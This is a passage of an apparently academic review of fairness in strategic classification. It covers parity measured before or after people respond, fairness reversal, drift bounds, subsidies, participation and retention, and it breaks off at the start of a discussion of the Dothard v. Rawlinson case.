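The strategic learner with z behaves much as Proposition 5 predicts. It is the most accurate on both datasets, and only one or two groups apply. Removing z lowers its accuracy by five percentage points on adult and about two on bank, and more groups apply. On one bank split, the learner without z could keep a large and important group above the application threshold only when c was at most 0.725.

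Dropping z helped mainly when costs were low. At c = 0.8, an average of 1.0 groups applied on adult and 1.5 on bank when the learner did not use z, compared with 1.0 and 1.1 when it did. A high cost can keep most groups from applying to a group-blind learner, even though that learner has less control over which groups apply.

### What the parity penalty changed

On the adult dataset, the penalty brought the order of precision much closer to the order of base rates. Horowitz and colleagues take this as support for Proposition 6. The r² of 0.85 is weaker support than it appears, because there are only four groups and r² is also high when the order is reversed. It fell to 0.537 at c = 0.8 and 0.198 at c = 0.85, slightly below the r² for the learner without a penalty. On the bank dataset, it was never above 0.5.

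The result is also compatible with the gap in the proposition's proof, because a linear classifier that does not take z as an input can only make true positive rates differ between groups to a limited extent.

Participation fell. On the adult dataset at c = 0.7, an average of 0.6 groups applied, compared with 2.5 for the learner without z and without the penalty. At c = 0.675, the averages were 0.2 and 3.0. An average of 0.6 over ten splits means that nobody applied in at least four of them. Accuracy among applicants is undefined in those splits, so the 86.5% at c = 0.7 presumably comes from the others.

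The parity constraint may not be the only reason the parity version often had no applicants. On the bank dataset, the separate penalty for having no applicants had a weight of 1/6 for the learner with z but only 1/64 for the parity version, and a larger weight might have kept more groups applying. On the adult dataset, however, both versions used 1/6, and the parity version still often had no applicants.

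Horowitz and colleagues also measured social cost, the share of qualified people who do not apply. It was high for the strategic learner with z. The parity version and the threshold-tuning learner had similar social costs, and the learner that left out z had the lowest when c was low. They conclude that the firm's accuracy comes at a social cost that parity does not reduce, and call for other ways to get qualified people from all groups to apply.

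These experiments do not test the argument for measuring parity on p, the whole population, instead of on p^f, the population that applies. They penalized every parity classifier for unequal scores over the whole training population, never among applicants alone. A direct test would train a group-aware learner under each version of parity, check its final selection rates and count the qualified people who apply. Whether a linear learner could keep a group out under either version on the census or bank data is an open question.

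## The case for parity after people respond

Parity on p, the population of everyone who could apply, compares groups as they are before anyone reacts to the classifier. Some researchers who study how people adapt to classifiers think this comparison is made too early. By the time a lender decides who gets a loan, some people will have paid off a credit card or found a better job to qualify. These researchers think parity should compare whom the lender accepts after those changes.

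Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, object that the usual fairness constraints include the classifier f but not the distribution of people that eventually results from it. A firm can satisfy such a constraint when it announces its rule and still widen group differences over the following years. They would compare groups on the later distribution instead.

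### Parity that does not survive the response

Suppose scores in group A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores in group B between 0 and 0.8. A firm sets a threshold of 0.6 for A and 0.48 for B, so it accepts 40% of each group. People then try to raise their scores. Members of A can add up to 0.2, perhaps because they can afford tutors, while members of B can add only 0.05.

Anyone in A who started at 0.4 or above can now get in, so A's selection rate rises to 60%. In B, the lowest starting score that can get in falls to 0.43, and the selection rate rises to about 46%. A firm that foresees this can instead set the thresholds at 0.8 for A and 0.53 for B.

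| Thresholds (A, B) | Selection rates before the response | Selection rates after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.48 | 40%, 40% | 60%, 46% |
| 0.8, 0.53 | 20%, 34% | 40%, 40% |

The response adds 20 percentage points to A's rate and about six to B's, so thresholds in this range can't produce equal rates both before and after people respond. An inspector who applied the classifier to people's original scores would pass the first firm and fail the second, although the first ends up accepting a much larger share of A than of B.

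The second pair of thresholds accepts the same people that the first pair would have accepted if nobody had responded. But half of those accepted in A started between 0.6 and 0.8 and now have to raise their scores to get in, compared with fewer than one in six of those accepted in B. Selection rates don't measure this burden. Milli and colleagues object that higher cut-offs burden qualified people, and here that objection applies mainly to A.

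The firm also has to forecast the response correctly. If members of A could not raise their scores, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.53 would accept 20% of A and 40% of B, whereas the original thresholds would have accepted 40% and 46%. A bad forecast can therefore produce a larger gap in acceptance rates than no forecast, at least until the firm sees the results and adjusts.

### Fairness reversal

A classifier trained to be fair can become less fair than one trained only for accuracy once people respond to it. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) call this a fairness reversal in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*. On the original data, the fair classifier has the smaller gap between groups in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. After people change their features, its gap is at least as large as that of the classifier trained only for accuracy. In this model,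 people are gaming the classifier, because the changes leave their true labels the same, and there is a fixed limit on how much each person can manipulate their features.

The next table uses the same two groups, but with one threshold for everybody. Everyone can now raise their score by up to 0.1, so both groups are equally good at gaming.

| Classifier | Rates before (A, B) | Gap | Rates after (A, B) | Gap |
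|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, threshold 0.6 | 40%, 25% | 15 points | 50%, 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| Fairer and stricter, threshold 0.9 | 10%, 0% | 10 points | 20%, 0% | 20 points |
| Fairer and more lenient, threshold 0.4 | 60%, 50% | 10 points | 70%, 62.5% | 7.5 points |

The stricter classifier narrows the gap by rejecting more members of A, many of whom fall just below its threshold. They can make a small change and be accepted again, but nobody in B is close enough to do the same. The gap then doubles, which makes the stricter classifier less fair than the conventional one. The lenient classifier narrows the gap by accepting more people from B, and it stays fairer than the conventional one.

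In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, an earlier version of the work, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) prove that when the classifier is a threshold on a single score, people's responses have the same effect as lowering the threshold on the original scores. This makes such cases easy to calculate. In the table, adding 0.1 to everyone's score is equivalent to lowering each threshold by 0.1.

Estornell and colleagues use this to prove that a reversal occurs at some budget if the fair classifier has the higher threshold. As the budget grows, both effective thresholds fall until each classifier accepts everyone and has no gap. The conventional classifier reaches this point first because its threshold started lower. Just before it does, its gap is shrinking to zero while the fair classifier still has a gap. They extend the result to many features, provided that the conventional classifier accepts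 everyone the fair one accepts.

This guarantees a reversal at some budget, though that budget might be so large that almost everyone gets in. In the example, a much smaller budget is enough. The stricter classifier becomes the less fair one once people can add more than 0.04 to their scores.

The converse needs more assumptions. Suppose that, as the threshold increases, accuracy rises steadily to a single peak and then falls steadily, while fairness falls steadily to a single low point and then rises steadily. Then a reversal occurs only when the fair classifier is stricter than the conventional one. The stricter threshold also makes the fair classifier more accurate than the conventional one at some budget, because gaming can only turn rejections into acceptances and a strict classifier accepts fewer people who have gamed it.

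A fair classifier tends to become stricter when the advantaged group is over-represented just above the conventional threshold, because rejecting people there closes the gap quickly. For selection rates, Estornell and colleagues prove that the fair classifier is stricter in their sense only up to a certain weight on fairness, which depends on the data. In their experiments, reversals were larger and more common at moderate weights, which a firm would probably choose if it wanted fairness without losing much accuracy.

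The experiments used five standard datasets, four kinds of conventional classifier and three methods of fair training, including the one by Agarwal and colleagues. The researchers simulated gaming by searching for changes within each person's budget that would get that person accepted. Reversals were common but not universal. The table gives the selection rates of three two-feature classifiers before any gaming.

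| Dataset and groups | Conventional | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Income (men, women) | 63%, 45% | 42%, 39% |
| Community crime (white, non-white) | 84%, 26% | 62%, 23% |
| Law school (white, non-white) | 64%, 35% | 62%, 51% |

On the income and crime data, fair training lowered both groups' acceptance rates, and Estornell and colleagues link this strictness to the reversals they found. On the law school data, it mostly raised the lower rate, and the fair classifier stayed fairer over a wide range of budgets. Reversals were even more pronounced for classifiers that used group membership, but in those tests people could also lie about their group.

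These results are a good reason not to rely on a parity check done before people respond. They are weaker evidence about what a well-designed rule can achieve, because neither classifier compared anticipates gaming. Estornell and colleagues leave classifiers that anticipate gaming to future work. They present their findings as a caution about fairness guarantees, not as a case against fair training.

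### How far parity can drift

A firm that can't predict the response exactly may still be able to limit the damage. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound the gap in selection rates on a new population using the gap on the old one and a measure of how much each group has changed. For two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_z √( r_z (1 − r_z) · Var(ω_z) ).

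Here r_z is the group's old selection rate. The ratio ω_z(x) is the share of the group with features x after the response divided by the share before it. If nobody in the group changes, the ratio is 1 everywhere and its variance is zero. The term r_z(1 − r_z) is largest when the classifier accepts half the group, so parity may be most fragile at that rate.

The bound holds because a group's selection rate changes by exactly the covariance between ω_z and the classifier's output. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is the expression under the sum. In stating the theorem, Chen and colleagues assume that people with given features remain as likely to be qualified as before, which gaming would violate. But the proof for selection rates doesn't use labels, so the bound holds for gaming too.

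In the example with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.48, suppose everyone in A who starts between 0.4 and 0.6 adds the full 0.2, and everyone in B who starts between 0.43 and 0.48 adds the full 0.05. The variance of the ratio is then 0.4 in A and 0.125 in B. The bound allows A's rate to move by 31 points and B's by 17, so the gap could reach 48 points, but the actual gap is about 14. The bound is loose partly because it allows for the two rates moving in opposite directions, whereas here both rise. If everyone stopped exactly at the threshold, the variance would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

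Chen and colleagues also derive a formula that limits the gap in selection rates under a particular model of strategic response, but the printed version omits the square root and gives a limit that is too low. In that model, people within a distance m of the threshold try to pass it, and those closer to it succeed more often. Suppose that scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.6, and m is 0.2 in one group and zero in the other. The first group's selection rate rises from 40% to 50% while the second's stays at 40%, which creates a gap of 10 percentage points. The printed formula allows a gap of only about three points, while the general theorem allows 18.

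Parity can also drift because people become better qualified. If the features of qualified people and of unqualified people are each distributed as before, the true and false positive rates stay fixed. A group's selection rate then changes by the change in its base rate multiplied by TPR_z − FPR_z. Suppose the share of the bank's young workers who would repay doubled from 10% to 20%. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 26%, their selection rate would rise from 30% to 34%, and the bank would no longer satisfy parity, though it would still satisfy equal opportunity. Chen and colleagues point out a trade-off between accuracy and maintaining parity, because a more accurate classifier has a larger difference between the two rates and so drifts further.

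They compared their bounds with changes in US census data on about 1.6 million people, using classifiers that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. For changes over time within a state, the bound on the gap between men and women was too high but of the right order of magnitude. For classifiers moved from one state to another, it was useful only at some thresholds. None of these changes were responses to a classifier, so the comparison is a better test of the mathematics than of predictions about behaviour.

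### When people become better qualified

The argument for parity after people respond is strongest when their responses change whether they are qualified. Parity and equalised odds conflict only when base rates differ, so a classifier that leads both groups to the same base rate can satisfy both criteria.

Somerstep and colleagues build their proposal on this. They require groups to have equal selection rates, true and false positive rates, precision, and base rates, all measured after people respond. Their version of equal precision also applies to the people the firm rejects. Together, these conditions mean that group membership gives no information about a person's qualification or the firm's decision.

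They first prove that a simple hiring rule cannot equalize both qualifications and error rates across groups. In their model, workers decide how much to invest in their skills, and a firm hires those whose assessment passes a threshold. One group either starts with lower skills or has more difficulty improving them, but not both. A single threshold leaves the gap in qualifications in place. To close it, the firm has to give that group a stronger incentive to invest, which requires a different threshold, and different thresholds produce different error rates.

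A firm that assesses several skills can weight the ones people are able to improve so that the disadvantaged group catches up. It can then even out the error rates by adjusting the weights on skills people can't change, which doesn't affect anyone's incentive to improve. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if there are enough skills of each kind, assuming bell-shaped skill distributions and simple costs. The weights differ between groups, so the classifier has to use group membership.

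Their training method requires a correct model of how people will respond and a way to find the best classifier given that model. They acknowledge that the second requirement is a strong assumption. In their hiring model, the workforce adapts slowly as new workers replace those who retire. The constraints apply only to the eventual result, so a firm could comply with them and still treat a generation of workers unequally along the way.

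In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who choose between gaming, which raises only their score, and improvement, which also makes them qualified. Improvement takes more effort but usually raises the score further. They compare two firms that enforce the same criterion, either parity or equal opportunity. The firm that foresees people's choices enforces it on the population after the response, while the firm that doesn't enforces it on the original population, and its classifier fails the criterion once people respond.

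In this model, a fairness constraint can discourage people from improving. Firms usually satisfy it by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold, so more people in that group are accepted by gaming or without doing anything. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that under certain conditions this reduces improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged one, whether or not the firm anticipates how people will respond.

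They then simulated the effect using credit scores for borrowers, where 34% of Black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers would repay. When the firm did not anticipate how borrowers would respond, fairness constraints left fewer Black borrowers qualified than no constraint. When the firm did anticipate this, it lowered the threshold for Black borrowers only slightly under parity, and more people in both groups became qualified.

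The size of these effects is doubtful because the simulated responses are very large. The researchers cite evidence that improvement typically adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but they model this as a gain of 45% to 85% of the scoring range. Credit scores commonly run from 300 to 850, so a gain of 65 points is about 12% of the range.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, change the consequences of a decision as well as the decision itself. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, and that choice is their true label. Someone in group z complies if the personal cost is at most

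s_z · (TPR_z − FPR_z),

where s_z, the stakes, is what a favourable decision is worth to members of that group. The institution first equalises the true and false positive rates, by randomising some decisions. It then sets the stakes so that the same share of each group complies. Both groups end up with the same proportions of correct and incorrect decisions of every kind, so precision and selection rates are equal too.

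In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups but average 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 50 points, stakes of 0 for the first group and 2 for the second bring compliance to 50% in both. Stakes of 2 and 4 would bring it to 84% in both. In each case, the same decision has to be worth more to people in the second group, and they prove that such a difference is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout.

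Another example shows that equalising compliance can reduce it in both groups. Half of one group and 84% of the other would comply without incentives. If the stakes are the same for both groups, the institution can equalise compliance only by penalising it, until just 16% of each group complies. This outcome satisfies parity after people respond. Penn and Patty exclude such schemes by separately requiring that classification not reduce compliance in any group.

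| Work | What people can change | What is equal after the response |
|---|---|---|
| Somerstep and colleagues | Skills, and through them qualifications | Selection rates, error rates, precision and base rates |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Scores, with or without qualifications | Selection rates or true positive rates |
| Penn and Patty | Qualifications | Error rates and precision, with equal selection rates as a result |

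### Who is counted after the response

In all these models, everyone stays in the population after responding to the classifier. Somerstep and colleagues explicitly assume that each group's share of the population stays constant whatever the classifier does. Someone who takes a course or hides a debt changes their features but remains in the comparison, so measuring parity after people respond leaves no one out.

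In Horowitz and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the set of applicants changes, so measuring late removes everyone who stayed away.

Chen and colleagues mention both kinds of response, which behave very differently under their bound. Suppose that only a share s of a group applies. The variance of ω_z is then 1/s − 1, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. If a classifier accepts 40% of a group and only those people apply, the selection rate among applicants rises from 40% to 100%, exactly the 60 points that the bound allows. If nobody in the group applies, there are no features to compare and the bound can't be used.

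The choice between measuring before and after therefore combines two separate questions, which people to count and which features to use for them. The argument against measuring among applicants is about the people. The argument for measuring after the response is about the features. A rule can accept both by counting everyone who could apply and using the features they would have after responding:

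P(f(x′) = 1 | z) equal for every z, with the probability taken over p,

where x′ is a person's features after the response. If people can only change their features, this is parity after the response. If they can only choose whether to apply, x′ equals x and this is parity on p.

The difference matters when people both raise their scores and choose whether to apply. Suppose the thresholds are again 0.6 and 0.48, and each group has 1,000 members who know their own scores and apply only if they can get in. About 600 people from A and 460 from B raise their scores where necessary and apply, and the firm accepts them all. The selection rate among applicants is 100% in both groups, as it would be at any other thresholds that let some people in. Under the combined rule, the rates are 60% and 46%, so the firm fails the parity test.

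So the two views don't conflict in principle, but a practical disagreement remains. A regulator can check parity on original features before a firm uses its classifier, but applying the combined rule that early requires predicting everyone's response. Waiting until people have responded helps only with those who apply, because someone who doesn't apply has no reason to take the course or pay off the debt, so their x′ remains hypothetical. A regulator who expects small responses, or who doubts the predictions, has a reasonable case for using original features.

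The combined rule also leaves a group-aware learner the loophole it has under parity on p. The firm that would accept 300 members of A at random and the best 300 members of B still satisfies the rule, since nobody's features change and the rates are 30% in both groups. Actual acceptances as a share of everyone who could apply would be 0% for A and 30% for B. This measure is taken after people respond and needs no hypothetical features. But it would count against a firm when members of a group stay away for reasons the firm didn't cause, such as better offers elsewhere.

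## The case for regulating participation itself

A favourable prediction doesn't help someone who never applies. When the firm in the two-group example picks 300 members of A at random, it would accept 30% of each group, but nobody in A gets a job. Some researchers would therefore go beyond predictions and directly address who applies, who leaves, and the burdens that influence those decisions.

### Counting people who don't apply

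A simple measure of this kind is the share of a whole group that applies and gets in:

P(a = 1 and ŷ = 1 | z), with the probability taken over p.

Anyone who stays away counts as not accepted. When each group applies or stays away as a whole, the measure equals r_z for a group that applies and zero for one that doesn't. In the two-group example with c = 0.7, it gives these results.

| Classifier | Who applies | Selection rates on p (A, B) | Apply and get in (A, B) |
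|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate screening | Both groups | 50%, 30% | 50%, 30% |
| Everyone in A, best 300 in B | B only | 100%, 30% | 0%, 30% |
| Random 300 in A, best 300 in B | B only | 30%, 30% | 0%, 30% |
| Best 300 in each group | Both groups | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

Only the last classifier has equal rates on the new measure. Both methods of keeping A away give rates of 0% for A and 30% for the other group, even though one of them, random selection, satisfies parity on p.

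The measure also needs less data than parity on p. A firm knows how many people it accepted from each group, so a regulator only has to find out how many people in each group could have applied, not what their features are.

It also forces the firm to select reasonably well in every group, because nobody applies from a group whose precision is below c. But this works only if people know the precision for their own group. If the firm that picks from A at random published a single figure for everyone, 72.5%, both groups would apply and the measure would be 30% in each, but members of A would lose an average of 0.2 of the job's value each time the firm accepted one of them. Horowitz and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which statistics to publish, and they see this choice as a possible tool for regulators.

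### All groups or none

Suppose a regulator requires selection rates to be equal across groups. If the firm accepts at least one applicant from one group, people from every other group must also apply and be selected at the same rate. Otherwise, the rate must be zero for every group.

Precision in a group can't exceed μ_z / r, where μ_z is the group's base rate and r is the common selection rate, so attracting every group requires r ≤ μ_z / c for each one. The bank's young workers have a base rate of 10%, so with c = 0.5, r can be at most 20%. The bank could then accept at most 1,200 of its 6,000 experienced workers, although 2,000 would repay, and even that would require perfect information about the young workers.

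If a firm has poor information about one group, it may be able to meet the requirement only by hiring nobody. Suppose the firm in the two-group example could also hire from a third group, C, in which 40% of people are qualified but the firm's features reveal nothing about which ones. Precision in C is 40% whomever the firm accepts, so nobody in C applies. To comply, the firm must hire nobody from A or B either, giving up the 561 people it would have hired by accepting the best 300 in each.

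If a regulator exempted groups that the firm can't assess, it would reward the firm for failing to collect useful information about a group it would rather do without. The other way to get group C to apply is to make applying cheaper or easier.

### Subsidies for one group

Horowitz and colleagues propose that a social planner, such as a government, pay part of the test cost for candidates from a group it wants to promote. With a subsidy of s_z, group z applies if

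prc_z ≥ c − s_z.

They intend the subsidy to move a group up the order of base rates under parity on p. That order holds if the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity. B's precision is then 0.6 times A's, so it cannot exceed 60%. If the test costs 0.7 of the job's value (c = 0.7), B needs a subsidy of at least 0.1 of that value, which is a seventh of the cost of the test. B needs more if the firm's precision in A is below 100%.

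| Precision in A | Precision in B | Subsidy B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 92% | 55% | 0.15 |
| 82% | 49% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 42% | 0.28 |

A stops applying if its precision falls below 70%, so a subsidy of 0.28 ensures that B applies whenever A does. The general formula for the subsidy is c(1 − μ_B/μ_A).

Horowitz and colleagues also give a formula that treats the subsidy as an addition to the group's base rate, replacing μ_z with μ_z + s_z · μ. The amount added should be s_z · μ / prc, because their formula mistakenly multiplies the subsidy by overall precision. In the first row, where overall precision is 80%, their formula would give a required subsidy of 0.125 instead of 0.1.

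The planner, not the firm, pays the subsidy. In the first row, if the firm accepts 300 people from B, 180 are hired and the other 120 fail the test. The tests cost B's members the equivalent of 210 jobs, so with the 180 jobs they gain and a subsidy worth 30, the group just breaks even. Under parity alone, B could have 95% precision and would need no subsidy.

Raising the value of the job has the same effect on who applies, and is closer to what Penn and Patty do when they vary the stakes. Raising it by one-sixth for members of B would lower their c from 0.7 to 0.6.

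### How a firm can respond to subsidies

A subsidy does not change the firm's objective. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a subsidised group will apply only if including it does not reduce the accuracy the firm could otherwise achieve. They also show that a large enough subsidy guarantees that a group applies, provided that its higher-scoring members are more likely to be qualified. Precision then never falls below the base rate μ_z, so the group applies whenever its subsidy s_z is greater than c − μ_z, which is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

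A group-aware firm can get around the guarantee by selecting badly on purpose. Accurate screening of A rejects 500 people, of whom 90 are qualified. If the firm instead accepted 300 of those 500 at random, precision in A would be 18%, and the planner would have to offer 0.52 of the job's value to attract the group. Selection rates on p would still be 30% in both groups.

If the firm paid for the tests, candidates would have little reason to stay away, but the firm would bear the cost of every unqualified person it accepted. It might then prefer to reject everyone in A, so a rule such as parity on p would still be necessary to prevent that.

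Research on people who change their features has found a similar problem. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that an institution may respond to subsidies for a disadvantaged group by raising its cut-off. In some cases, nobody in either group gains, and some people in both groups are worse off. By contrast, *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that lowering everybody's costs reduces the gap in costs between groups, eventually to zero. That result assumes the institution doesn't change what it reveals to people about how to get accepted. The 2018 result allows the institution to react, as a planner should expect a strategic learner to do.

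Some planners cannot restrict a subsidy to one group. In *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (2023), an outside party gives everyone the same subsidy. Highly skilled people who lacked the means to make more effort use the subsidy to make it, but most less skilled people don't, which helps the institution tell them apart. In Horowitz and colleagues' model, candidates don't know whether they are qualified, so a uniform subsidy can't sort them this way. In the first row of the table, paying both groups 0.1 would also get group B to apply, but it would double the cost if the firm accepted 300 people from each group.

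### Equalising the cost of responding

Another approach is to compare what it costs each group to get accepted. Milli and colleagues call the difference the social gap. They worry that high costs may stop people from participating, and that those who get in may stay at a disadvantage, for example while they repay student loans. They prove that when one group has lower scores or higher costs of changing its features, anything the institution does to improve its results under strategic behaviour widens the gap.

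*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that equal selection rates do not remove this gap. If cost is proportional to the distance a person has to move, at the same rate for both groups, the gap is the share of people rejected times the difference between the groups' average distances from their cut-offs. The rate can also differ between groups.

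For example, take the two groups whose scores run from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 0.8, with the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.48 that accept 40% of each. If raising a score by one point costs 1 in A and 2 in B, the average cost of reaching the cut-off is 0.18 per member of A and 0.29 per member of B, counting zero for people already above it. To equalise these costs, the firm would have to lower B's cut-off to about 0.38. It would then accept 53% of B but still 40% of A, so equal costs and equal selection rates can conflict.

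Keswani and Celis train classifiers with a limit on the cost gap. In a simulation with 500 people per group, they made one group's scores twice as spread out as the other's. As the spread grew, the cost gap grew for a classifier with a limit on differences in selection rates, but stayed close to zero for theirs. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the other classifier's limit allowed selection rates to differ by up to 40 percentage points.

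Their measure of a group's cost records zero for people who give up. They define it as the cost the group's members would incur if each responded in their own best interest, and someone for whom the change costs more than acceptance is worth would do nothing. Their formula for the gap instead counts the full cost of reaching the cut-off for everyone below it. The formula is better for studying participation because the definition doesn't distinguish a prohibitive cost from no cost.

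Individuals' costs can also differ widely even when average costs are equal. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that any fixed cut-off violates individual fairness, the requirement that similar people be treated similarly. The paper studies fairness both in people's costs and in the predictions made about them.

### When people leave over time

So far, people have made one decision about whether to apply. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, study a system that people join and leave repeatedly. The number of users in group k changes according to

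N_k(t + 1) = N_k(t) · π_k(t) + β_k,

where π_k(t) is the share of current users who stay and β_k is the number of new arrivals. If 100 people from each group arrive in every period and retention is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500 users.

Retention in turn depends on the classifier. At each step, the decision-maker minimises errors among current users, subject to a criterion such as statistical parity. Under parity, raising one group's cut-off lowers its selection rate, so the other group's cut-off must rise too. The decision-maker usually can't give each group its most accurate cut-off, so it compromises in favour of the larger group. Errors rise in the smaller group, more of its members leave, and the next compromise favours that group even less. If retention in the example moved to 92% and 75%, the groups would settle at 1,250 and 400 users.

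Zhang and colleagues prove that under these conditions a group's share of users keeps moving in whichever direction it first moves. The proof assumes that the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and are growing, that the classifier uses cut-offs on a single feature, and that people are more likely to leave when their group's error rate is higher. The same happens under equal opportunity or one shared cut-off. Without any such constraint, the decision-maker could choose the best cut-off for each group regardless of the groups' sizes, and this feedback would disappear.

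They ran simulations in which scores followed truncated bell curves. Under parity, equal opportunity or a shared cut-off, one group came to dominate the system, sometimes even when more people from the other group were arriving. Requiring equal error rates kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals. The researchers also ran a test on US census data with simulated departures, but it did not include statistical parity.

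They conclude that a criterion should equalise whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the right criterion is equal error rates. In the two-group example, the firm would then have to make about 180 errors in B instead of 30 to match its best result in A. If people leave because the firm rejects them, as Zhang and colleagues suggest may happen with loans and jobs, the right criterion is parity, provided that both groups react to rejection in the same way. If people respond to precision, as in Horowitz and colleagues' model, the right criterion is equal precision. The results are therefore more a reason to find out why people leave before choosing a criterion than an argument against parity in particular.

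### Putting participation into the constraint

*Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) limits differences in participation directly. It defines a group's participation rate, ρ_z, as the share of its prospective users who choose to use a service, and requires the variance of these rates across groups to be at most ε. In the two-group example, the variance is 0.25 when only group B applies and zero when both groups do.

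To satisfy this limit, a firm has to predict how people will respond. Retraining on current users isn't enough, because they have already decided to participate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of research on predictions that change the population, calls a model stable if it is the best model for the population that results from using it. The classifier that attracts only B is stable, so retraining it on applicants would not bring A back.

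Raab and colleagues' method instead estimates how small changes in a policy affect participation, for instance by trying two versions on different users. While inequality in participation exceeds a set limit, each update must reduce it. After that, the method improves the firm's results while staying within the limit. They prove that, with small enough updates, the method settles on a policy that satisfies the limit and that small changes can't improve. In their experiments on census and film-preference data, with simulated participation, it always reached such a policy, while two other methods rarely did. One of these ignored the policy's effect on participation. The other accounted for that effect when improving the firm's results, but not when dealing with inequality between groups.

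The researchers warn that participation may remain very unequal for a long time before the method settles. The method also relies on people responding gradually to the quality of service. In one illustration, 17% of a group takes part when quality is 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 83% when it is 0.70. But in Horowitz and colleagues' model, a whole group switches at once when precision reaches c, so small trials would usually show no effect.

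The two models differ most in what the firm wants. Raab and colleagues assume that the firm benefits from every additional user, which excludes firms that would rather get rid of some users. Their firm would count correct decisions, so it would prefer accepting the best 300 people in each group, with 1,722 correct decisions, to attracting B alone, with 970. Horowitz and colleagues' firm cares about the percentage correct, so it would prefer attracting B alone, at 97%, to accepting the best 300 in each group, at 86.1%. A limit on participation gaps is therefore much easier to enforce on a firm that wants more users.

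More recent work looks at cases where fairness may increase later participation. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) studies virtual power plants, which coordinate many households' electricity use, and argues that sharing requests more fairly can keep households taking part and increase later profits. It cites evidence from iFlex, a Norwegian experiment, that taking part encourages further participation. In *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection With Positive Reinforcement*, Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024) consider a similar hypothesis that, in college admissions and hiring, slightly favouring applicants from under-represented groups will lead more people from those groups to apply in later rounds.

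### Paying people to stay

Incentives to stay raise their own fairness problems. *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement* (Freund and Hssaine, 2022) describes an organisation that pays rewards to workers or customers, who are less likely to leave when they receive more. Some types of people respond more to rewards than others, so the cheapest policy may be to pay different types different amounts.

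Offering everyone the same reward in each period does not fully prevent this. Suppose a platform pays 10 in a month when it has 80 workers of one type and 20 of another, then pays 4 in a month when the numbers are reversed. Everyone who works in the same month earns the same amount, but the average monthly payment is 8.8 for the first type and 5.2 for the second. Freund and Hssaine therefore add a requirement that both types face the same rewards on average over time.

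They prove that, in a large market, a policy that draws rewards from the same distribution in every period earns almost as much as any other policy that meets both requirements. The distribution needs at most two reward levels. An organisation can still earn far more by ignoring the requirements, learning who would stay for less and paying those people less. Equal rewards also don't produce equal participation, because the types still differ in how readily they leave. A planner who wanted equal retention would have to pay them differently, as Horowitz and colleagues' targeted subsidies do.

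### Preferences and the size of the pool

People stay away from jobs for many reasons besides deterrence. Suppose only a third of A's members want this kind of work, whatever the firm does, and they are as likely to be qualified as the rest. If the firm accepts the best 300 people in each group, 10% of A and 30% of B apply and get in. To raise A's figure to 30%, the firm would have to accept 900 of its 1,000 members. Precision would then be at most 56%, so even those who wanted the job would stop applying. The firm could instead comply by accepting only 100 people from B, but its hires would fall from 377 to about 190.

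Preference is also hard to distinguish from deterrence. In the job market that Dai and colleagues simulated, employers without a parity policy would score close to zero on the participation measure, even though people left them because they had found better prospects elsewhere.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring precision of at least c in every group. This would make applying worthwhile and leave people free to decide against it. In the first table, accurate screening and the best 300 in each group would pass, while the two classifiers that keep group A from applying would fail. But the regulator would need reliable information about who is qualified and a figure for c, which varies from person to person. The rule would also be impossible to meet for a group like C unless the test cost less.

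The participation measure does not require that information, but like parity on p, it depends on who counts as able to apply. A regulator who overestimates the size of A could fail a firm that treats both groups equally.

Data from companies that supply screening software could help with such estimates. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3 million people who submitted 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. The algorithms always give the same result for the same input, so the researchers could calculate how each person would have fared at every position, including those they never applied for. A regulator could use this method to assess how an employer's algorithm would treat people who applied only elsewhere. The method would miss people who applied nowhere, and it can't show which of the people who applied elsewhere would have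 wanted the job.

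## How law, audits and admissions data treat the applicant pool

Regulators who want to count people who never applied have to decide who those people are. US courts and agencies have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly over written tests and physical requirements. Their disputes offer evidence on whether anyone can measure selection rates outside the applicant pool and what goes wrong when people measure them only within it. The disputes are weaker evidence about strategic learners, because nobody in these cases proved that a firm had trained a classifier to pass a parity test by changing who applied.

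### Height and weight limits for prison guards

Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate in correctional psychology, applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. The state rejected her because she weighed less than 120 pounds, the minimum under a law that also required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. She sued on behalf of women in her position, and *Dothard v. Rawlinson* reached the US Supreme Court in 1977.

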